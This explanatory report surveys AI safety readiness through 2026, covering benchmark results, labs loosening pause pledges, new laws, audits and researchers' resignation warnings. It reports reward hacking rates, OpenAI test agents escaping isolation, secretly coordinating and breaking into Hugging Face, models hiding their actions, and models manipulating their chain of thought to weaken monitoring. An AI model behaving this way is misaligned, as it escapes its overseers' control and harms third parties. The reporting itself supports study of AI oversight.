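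In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched an independent tracker that covers 17 benchmarks and shows wide differences in models' safeguards, as described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models. Even at the lower rate, if each target's risk were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting into at least one of 30 targets and about a 90% chance with 100.

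Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models' protections against chemical and biological misuse were less effective against persistent attackers.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. But its cofounder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, became chair of OpenAI's safety committee in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first on reward hacking. This is not evidence of bias, but it does show how hard it is to find expert evaluators with no ties to the labs. The institute's 2026 survey asked companies to declare such financial and governance ties.

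### What happened to the promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. The institute's reviewers called this moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

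OpenAI loosened its safety rules in April 2025. Its new Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework also dropped persuasion from the risks it graded.

Anthropic made the larger change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It promised instead to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

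Anthropic relaxed a rule it had set for itself because, it argued, a pause by one careful developer might leave the world less safe. Less careful developers would continue and set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most capable models. Steven Adler had described the same trap a year earlier, but he wanted regulation to get the labs out of it.

The argument has some force, because a pause that only hands the lead to a rival may gain no time. But it makes the promise weakest when it matters most. Stanford HAI described the leading models in 2026 as nearly indistinguishable. While that lasts, no lab has a significant lead, and a lab that pauses only when it has one will hardly ever pause. Anthropic's safeguards were once certain to be ready before its own AGI, because the company would have delayed AGI until they were, but now they may be late.

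Anthropic and OpenAI still said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The institute noted that each offer depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies had said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

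Other parts of the frameworks improved. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and its internal use of models, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. The institute still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. At OpenAI, leaders could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

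### The two agencies Brundage wanted Congress to fund

Brundage had named two steps that needed only money and political will, both involving agencies in the Commerce Department. He wanted Congress to "robustly fund" the US AI Safety Institute so that the government could think clearly about AI policy. He also wanted it to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, so that somebody in government would know where advanced chips go after they leave the country. He called the bureau severely understaffed.

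He cared about chips because they are easier to control than the other things AI needs, such as software and ideas. Officials can find chips, count them and stop people from buying them, and only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced ones.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presenting the change as a turn towards innovation and national security. The centre kept testing models, including those of China's DeepSeek. Because the administration decides much of what the centre is for, extra money from Congress would now pay for something different from what Brundage had in mind. Still, the ability to test models makes the government better prepared.

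Export policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Earlier rules had kept those chips out of the country. A year later Wiblin thought there were probably majorities in both parties for restoring and strengthening the controls, and for more enforcement against chip smuggling. The bureau's job has become harder because it has to monitor legal chip sales as well as smuggling.

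In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, a use that Brundage's essay had not mentioned. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In April, Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations. When the company released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June, the department ordered it suspended within days. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the block on foreigners' access began on 12 June and ended on 30 June. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government then asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. OpenAI released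 the model to the public on 9 July.

Brundage had worried that there was not enough time to build new institutions and wanted to see what governments could do under existing laws. The best evidence that the US government had become readier since 2024 is that officials halted a frontier model within days without any new law. But they acted on one kind of danger, cyberattacks, which Anthropic had itself announced. They might be much slower to act on a danger that the developer had not noticed or had not disclosed.

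### New laws

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million. If it thought the Commission would catch only half of all violations, its expected fine would be at most $300 million, which may be less than it could earn by releasing a model a few months early.

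Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the 2026 index, but this is weak evidence that the law is ineffective, because the institute stopped collecting data for it two months before the Commission's new powers began.

American states have moved faster than Congress. A year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to the state, and to protect whistleblowers. The framework need not contain any particular threshold, so a company may weaken it as long as it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January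 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The institute also lists Illinois' SB 315 among the state laws in force or on the way.

These laws make it riskier for a company to lie about its safety work or hide an incident, but they set no standard that a model must meet before release. Congress could set one, but Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need as many as 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin expected narrower measures, such as a duty to secure model weights, to have a much better chance.

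### Brundage's own answer: audits

Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promotes independent audits as a way for companies to prove their models safe without revealing their secrets. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported the launch in January 2026. An auditor can see confidential material and publish only the conclusion, as an accountant does with a company's books.

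Brundage did not count on governments to make audits compulsory. He thought insurers might do it first, for example by refusing to cover a business that relies on an AI model unless the model had been independently audited. Investors putting billions into the labs might also insist on audits, to avoid taking on unknown risks. Brundage said that insurers were moving quickly and that one of them, the AI Underwriting Company, had donated to AVERI.

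Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they care about losses that customers can claim for, and they have little reason to charge for a catastrophe that would bankrupt them, because they could not pay the claims. The audits they demand would therefore probably be strongest on everyday failures and weakest on the extreme risks that worried Brundage most.

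By the end of 2026, the labs had begun to give outsiders access. In December, thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Their usefulness will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their findings.

| Respect | Late 2024 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for AGI, as the index grades it | Best grade D+ (Anthropic) | Best grade D+ (Anthropic and OpenAI), July 2026 |
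| Security of model weights | RAND's scale is new | Anthropic claims protection from most non-state attackers but not the strongest states |
| Promises to pause | Anthropic and OpenAI would hold a model back until its safeguards were ready | Four labs have weakened such pledges |
| US AI Safety Institute | Brundage asks Congress for robust funding | Renamed in 2025 and still testing models |
| US export controls | Bureau "severely understaffed", in Brundage's view | Looser for chips, but used in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models |
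| EU law | AI Act passed, duties for general-purpose models not yet in force | Commission can fine companies and withdraw models since August 2026 |
| US state law | SB 1047 vetoed in California | SB 53 in force in California, New York's law due in January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Brundage calls for ways to verify safety claims | AVERI campaigns for audits, and OpenAI accepts some embedded evaluators |

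## February to September 2026: warnings from Anthropic and Google DeepMind leavers

Nearly all the warnings of 2024 and early 2025 came from people leaving OpenAI. Nolan noted that Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, had largely escaped such criticism. In 2026 people leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave warnings, though not all of them were safety researchers or warned about AGI.

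### Sharma: a world in peril from several crises

On Monday 9 February, Mrinank Sharma announced on X that it was his last day at Anthropic and posted the letter he had sent to colleagues. He had joined in 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users, built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases.

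He wrote almost nothing about that. He warned that "the world is in peril", not just from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". A footnote says some people call this a "poly-crisis" underpinned by a "meta-crisis", and cites a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* complained that he never named the crises.

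Leike had written about one company and its next models, and Brundage about every frontier lab and the world's ability to govern AI. Sharma wrote more broadly still, about humanity's wisdom, which he thought had to grow as fast as its power to affect the world "lest we face the consequences". That resembles a "not on track" claim, but nobody can measure how much wisdom is missing or how quickly it is growing. He also gave no date, so no later event could show that he was wrong.

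He came closest to a checkable claim when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society, and inside Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he gave no example. Fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally. He may have been hinting at that decision, since as head of a safeguards team he may well have known it was coming. But he didn't mention the pledge, and his words would fit ordinary commercial pressure at any company. Anthropic did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

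He planned to move back to Britain, become "invisible" for a while and perhaps study for a poetry degree. Many readers found this funny. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called the letter one of the wackiest its writer had read, and quoted an X user who said it had "main character energy (and footnotes)". Another user, Michal Podlewski, wrote that the AI safety resignation letter "is now a distinct literary genre" and that Leike, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Schulman and Christiano had already supplied enough material for a sizeable book.

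The joke was fair about the form, but it lumped together people who had made very different claims. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, and Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. A reader who treats them all as one genre has a reason to skip the next letter, even if it contains a checkable claim. Landymore suspected that such resignations are often advertisements for the person leaving or for a new startup, but he admitted that this did not fit Sharma, whose next step had little to do with the industry.

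### Turner: a broken promise about weapons

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on alignment, left Google DeepMind on 9 June. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) wrote that he left because Google sold its AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. After he left, several news outlets listed him among people who had quit over the danger of superintelligence, which was not the reason he gave.

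Turner's campaign began in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google supplied cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. The Pentagon was also pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and he soon tried to stop Google from agreeing. He gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also wrote a 25-page proposal to require human control over each use of force, ban AI profiling of people not already under investigation, and set up a seven-person review body. If the company's leaders overruled that body, this would be disclosed to all AI staff in a yearly report.

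On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an answer. In late April the press reported that Google had signed. Under the contract, the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

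This matters to readiness because it tests whether a lab keeps a promise when doing so is hard, though none of it is a forecast about AGI. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that the military would not use its technology. Google's AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban in February 2025. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the story "a cautionary tale". Turner concluded that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter account for the newsletter Transformer, he asked for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

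Hassabis had defended the opposite view to his biographer. He said that a governance board would probably fail when it mattered most, and that principles written years ahead would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He thought he could do more good by earning trust inside Google and having a seat at the table. Turner replied that a person in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. The contract has no binding limits even though Hassabis had a seat at the table, which is evidence against relying on one, but a single contract cannot settle which arrangement fails more often.

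Turner's own counterexample was Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms in late February even though the government threatened to label it a supply chain risk. That same week, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. A company can keep one promise while dropping another, so its conduct on weapons is a poor guide to its conduct near AGI.

One part of the essay does bear directly on AGI. Turner expected that any serious argument for the safety of Google's models would depend on people reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of deception. He guessed that the Pentagon would run the models in a sealed data centre that sends nothing back to Google and has no staff trained to do this monitoring. If he is right, the safeguard could work well in the lab but be missing where a misaligned model could do the most harm. This is a "not ready now" claim,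 but he had no inside knowledge of how the Pentagon would run the models.

NDTV (2026) reported that Turner's blog post about his departure argued that the risks of AI may be greater than people acknowledge and questioned whether safety research would be sufficient. That is a poor summary of an essay mostly about weapons, surveillance and broken pledges. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* reported that he left over concerns similar to Jacob Coxon's. The confusion probably came from Turner's September post supporting Coxon, which said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that "it was literally my day job to think about how to stop that". He shares that belief, but he didn't give it as his reason for leaving.

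### July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Between Turner's departure and the September resignations, researchers who feared losing control of AI gained a real example. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report, described how the agents had secretly used a message board to coordinate the attack.

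In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also published in August, says the company established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

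This is the clearest evidence in the period that a leading lab was "not ready now" in one respect. OpenAI could not contain its agents during a test, and took a week after the attack ended to trace it to them. Brundage had warned in 2024 that decisions about internal deployment would matter more and more, and these agents were not yet a public product.

The incident is weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system would want. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, which is closer to cheating in an exam than to seeking power. The test was also about hacking, so the agents were presumably already trying to break into something, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. A pessimist can answer that this is the worry, because the agents pursued an ordinary goal by means nobody wanted, and a more capable system doing the same could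 cause far more damage.

### Coxon: "gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and announced it on X that evening, US time. Some press reports give the day as Monday or Wednesday, and many copies of the post are dated 9 September. Revkin (2026) reprinted the whole thread the same night in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

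Coxon's job was to make models more capable, not to do safety research. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to RMF24, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. His work put him in a good position to judge how fast models were improving, but less so to judge the progress of alignment research.

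Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes well, he said, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". In his account, better information would help only OpenAI, because Anthropic's staff already know the danger and continue because of the race that Steven Adler had described in January 2025.

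These charges are about judgement, and Coxon did not name a safety rule that either company had broken. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected the pressure of competition to make companies cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* accurately summarised his view that the safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure it was under.

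In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, though several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. He wrote "could" without giving a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with the sentence.

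In interviews he was more precise about timing. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collected several of his answers. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because the worst current models could do was hack into infrastructure and cause a lot of damage. He told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", and WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". In November he told AFP that once AI systems do AI research themselves, they could compress decades of progress into months, which could produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

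Coxon said that people may lose control of AI by the end of 2027 and that everyone may be dead by the end of the decade. The first depends mostly on how fast AI can improve itself, which is close to what he worked on. The second also depends on what an uncontrolled system would do, and his job gave him no special knowledge of that.

In November, Coxon said that a slide in Anthropic's presentation to investors was an important factor in his decision to leave, as Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reported. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the slide charted, without numbers, its "pretraining compute multiplier" from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means that the company can train the same model with a quarter of the processing power. The chart includes a month after he left, so he had presumably seen earlier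 versions or the data behind it.

He thought the line showed "superexponential" progress. Each mark up the chart's vertical axis stands for a tenfold increase, so steady exponential growth, such as a doubling every year, appears as a straight line. If the line bends upwards, each doubling takes less time than the last. A reader can see this bend without numbers on the axis, but cannot tell whether the total gain was tenfold or ten-thousandfold. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would keep to his confidentiality agreement.

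According to a footnote on the slide, the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative, which casts doubt even on the bend. Omar Khattab of MIT said this made the chart empty of content. Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, replied that the footnote was standard legal language and that people should take the chart seriously. Anthropic did not comment, and Coxon granted that the chart does not strictly imply that software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. The chart is weak evidence for the public, but it may have been strong evidence for Coxon, who had seen the numbers.

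Coxon did offer solutions, although one X user quoted by The Indian Express complained that he had offered "zero solutions". He thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American labs to agree to slow down. He added that he did not feel "we're on track to prevent a global race", and that preventing one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The "not on track" part of his thread was therefore about politics, and he told AFP in November that AI had become "a political problem now, not a technical problem".

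His finances are mild evidence that he was sincere. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held OpenAI shares, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that he called them "blood money" at a Stanford event in November, explaining, "I like money, bro". A few days later he promised to give away their value. A pause would probably have made those shares less valuable, so his warning went against his own interest. At the Stanford event he also said he was not sure that leaving had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

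Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with 6.1 million for Leike's thread and about 1 million for Sharma's letter. He doubted that the argument explained the difference. By September 2026 a poll had found that 64% of Americans opposed building data centres rapidly, so Coxon reached a public that already disliked the industry.

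Lichtenberg also cited the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they hear it often, and then repeat it. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way. Coxon's post was sixteen times as popular as Leike's, but Leike gave the public more to check.

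### Chughtai: "not on track to solve alignment in time"

On 14 September, six days after Coxon's thread, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had recently resigned from Google DeepMind in London, where he worked on AGI safety and alignment. He wrote that AI could kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time" to prevent it. Hindustan Times quoted the post at length in *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*.

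Chughtai's warning was clearer than Coxon's about the missing preparation. "We are not on track to solve alignment in time," he wrote, because frontier capabilities were "improving much faster than our understanding of AI alignment". In the part of the post that Asianet Newsable quoted, he called that understanding "extremely rudimentary". Brundage, by contrast, had declined to say whether the labs were on track.

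A difference in speed is not enough to support that answer, because slow research can still finish in time if little of it is left. But Chughtai also thought that alignment had barely begun and that companies might succeed in building superintelligence "in the next few years". If both are true, the remaining work very probably needs more time than is left. He was well placed to judge the state of alignment research, since it was his field, but many people outside the field also felt able to forecast when superintelligence might be built.

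Coxon saw the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" that could make politicians and companies act, while Chughtai saw it as a small example of the disaster he feared. He wrote that misaligned superintelligences "may, much like the rogue AI agents" in that incident, escape control, possibly causing the "permanent disempowerment or death of humanity". The comparison holds for the escape, but it doesn't directly support the claim that escape could lead to extinction, because the agents did not try to hurt anyone as far as METR could tell.

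Chughtai made no specific accusation against Google. He said he was optimistic that people could still navigate AI safely if the companies coordinated to end their "manic race", and he planned to help more people work on catastrophic risks.

Two days before Chughtai's post, his former colleague Josh Engels explained why he too had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. He had joined METR, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reported that both men had resigned within days of Coxon's warning. But Engels wrote that he had left three weeks earlier, so Coxon may have prompted his announcement but cannot have prompted his departure. Engels cited models that had hacked organisations and hidden their actions. He did not think any one of these incidents was a major threat, but he doubted that current systems were safe enough to start improving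 themselves. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that he thought AI could cause serious harm within five years but found the chance hard to quantify.

### From unfinished preparation to dated disasters

| Leaver | Former job | Who or what is unready | Date given | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, February | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Humanity's wisdom | None | None |
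| Turner, June | Alignment at Google DeepMind | Company promises and the law | None | None |
| Coxon, September | Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies, and efforts to prevent a global race | Loss of control possible by the end of 2027, extinction by the end of the decade | None |
| Engels, September | AGI safety at Google DeepMind | The safety of current models | Serious harm possible within five years | None |
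| Chughtai, September | AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Alignment research | Superintelligence possible "in the next few years" | None |

In May and October 2024, Leike and Brundage said preparation was incomplete, and neither predicted a disaster. By September 2026, the people leaving talked mostly about outcomes and gave dates for them. Kokotajlo had already done this in 2024, so the change is one of emphasis. The Hugging Face attack and the speed of the models' improvement probably explain much of the change.

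The change makes the warnings harder to check. Anybody can examine the claim "No lab has solved alignment" today. "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade" has a date but no probability, so it is wrong only if the chance is zero. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, answered Coxon with an estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade". Ten years from September 2026 is September 2036, though many readers took his estimate as confirming Coxon's date. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 3.4% would fall before the end of 2029. Hubinger may well think the risk is concentrated in the early years, but he doesn't say so in that sentence.

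### What other forecasters expected

Coxon said that current models could not cause extinction, so his forecast can be no higher than the chance that much more capable systems arrive first. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, for example, cannot consistently give it more than a 20% chance of killing everyone before then. If they also think there is a 50% chance of losing control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone, their estimate should be 5%.

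Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. In July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put "weakly general AI" at August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" at October 2032.

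Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much stricter definition than the one Metaculus uses for weakly general AI. Another part comes from disagreement about speed, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even so, Metaculus forecasters as a group expected general AI nearly three years after the end of the decade, Coxon's date, which implies that they think his scenario is possible but unlikely.

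The view of Kokotajlo's forecasting group, AI Futures, was closer to Coxon's. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimated that the length of task that AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued from September 2026 to the end of 2027, the length would grow by a factor of 12 to 16. A model that can do a job that takes a skilled person two days would then be able to do one that takes five or six weeks. This makes Coxon's worry about AI systems doing AI research by the end of 2027 reasonable, but it does not show whether anyone would lose control of them.

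Estimates of the chance of extinction itself are usually a few per cent, though some are much higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of catastrophe of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" from people in the field. Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The typical answers were the same in AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey.

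Those answers fit Coxon's claim that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but they have no deadline, so they do not support his date. They also varied widely with the wording, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' median, over a period about one seventh as long.

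### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

People score an ordinary forecast by comparing the probability with what happened. In the common Brier score, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain scores 0.01 if it stays dry and 0.81 if it rains. One day proves little, but over a hundred days on which she says 10%, it should rain on about ten.

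The method works because honest forecasters get the best average score. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%. Someone who says 10% scores 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time, an average of 0.09. Someone who says 0% scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the other time, a worse average of 0.1.

Nobody would be alive to record the one case in ten where a 10% forecast of human extinction came true. People can only score forecasts in worlds where they survive, and there a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score while a forecast of 10% does worse, even if 10% was exactly right. A scoring rule that normally rewards honesty would therefore reward complacency. Betting has the same flaw, since nobody could collect on a correct bet that everyone would die.

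There is also only one case. A weather forecaster can be tested on hundreds of similar days, but humanity has no set of similar planets that built superintelligence whose failures it could count.

Humanity's survival to 2030 would be only very weak evidence against Coxon's warning. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2029, another gives 1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. Survival to 1 January 2030 would be 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second. An observer who saw it should therefore lower the first forecaster's chance of having been right from 50% to 48%.

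People who give warnings are also trying to prevent what they predict. Chughtai wrote about the "default trajectory", and Coxon wanted a ban on improving models. If governments imposed a ban and nobody died, it would be reasonable to conclude either that the ban had worked or that there had never been any danger.

Predictions about the steps before extinction are easier to score. Metaculus will be able to settle its question about weakly general AI, and Kokotajlo's 50% forecast for AGI by 2027 can be scored within months of the end of that year, provided people agree on what counts as AGI. Coxon's claim that things could be "out of control" by the same date can't be scored until that phrase is defined. After the Hugging Face attack, some people would say the claim had already come true.

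## September to November 2026: how current staff, executives, politicians and sceptics answered

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two senior colleagues still at the company publicly agreed with him within hours. Earlier leavers had rarely received such support.

### Agreement from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the rest of his reply, quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he credited Anthropic with doing what it could, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence and that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

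The first of those statements amounts to "not ready now". The second is weaker than "not on track", because "clearly" allows that Anthropic might be on track but unable to show it. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, but he feared a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

In 2023 Anthropic warned of unsolved research problems. In 2026 one of the people in charge of research on them said the largest was still unsolved, and the company no longer promised to pause on its own until it had solved that problem.

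Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps "in the next few years". He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, nobody can dismiss the leavers' warnings as coming from junior staff who never saw the whole picture. But Marks cited no survey, and he knows only one company well from the inside. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about safety, so its most senior people would be worried even if they had learned nothing alarming since.

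Nolan quotes Marks as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Asianet Newsable, Marks said the industry's tentative plan was to build an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. This is close to what OpenAI's Superalignment team proposed in 2023. It works only if each system is trustworthy enough to do the job honestly, which fits Hubinger's remark that there is no plan yet. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning the next one properly, the chance that ten handovers in a row all succeed would be about 60%. People could improve those odds by checking each generation before it trains the next, provided the checks work.

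### Pachocki: "no one is prepared"

Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist on the same question of checking. In it, Pachocki (2026) wrote of his concern that "no one is prepared" for what would follow if machine intelligence kept rising fast. Miles Brundage had said in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute that nobody was ready, but readers then had only his word for it. Now one of those leaders had written nearly the same thing on the company's own website.

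Pachocki also went further than Brundage. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with more and more computing power. This "not on track" claim is conditional, because it applies only to labs that keep scaling at maximum speed. Eight days later, Bilal Chughtai forecast unconditionally that the field would not solve alignment in time.

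His main technical reason concerned chain-of-thought monitoring, the reading of a model's written reasoning that Alex Turner expected any safety case for Google's models to depend on. OpenAI trains its models on the results of that reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. A model then gains nothing in training by hiding a bad intention there, and a monitor has a chance of spotting it. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this less and less, for three reasons:

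- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

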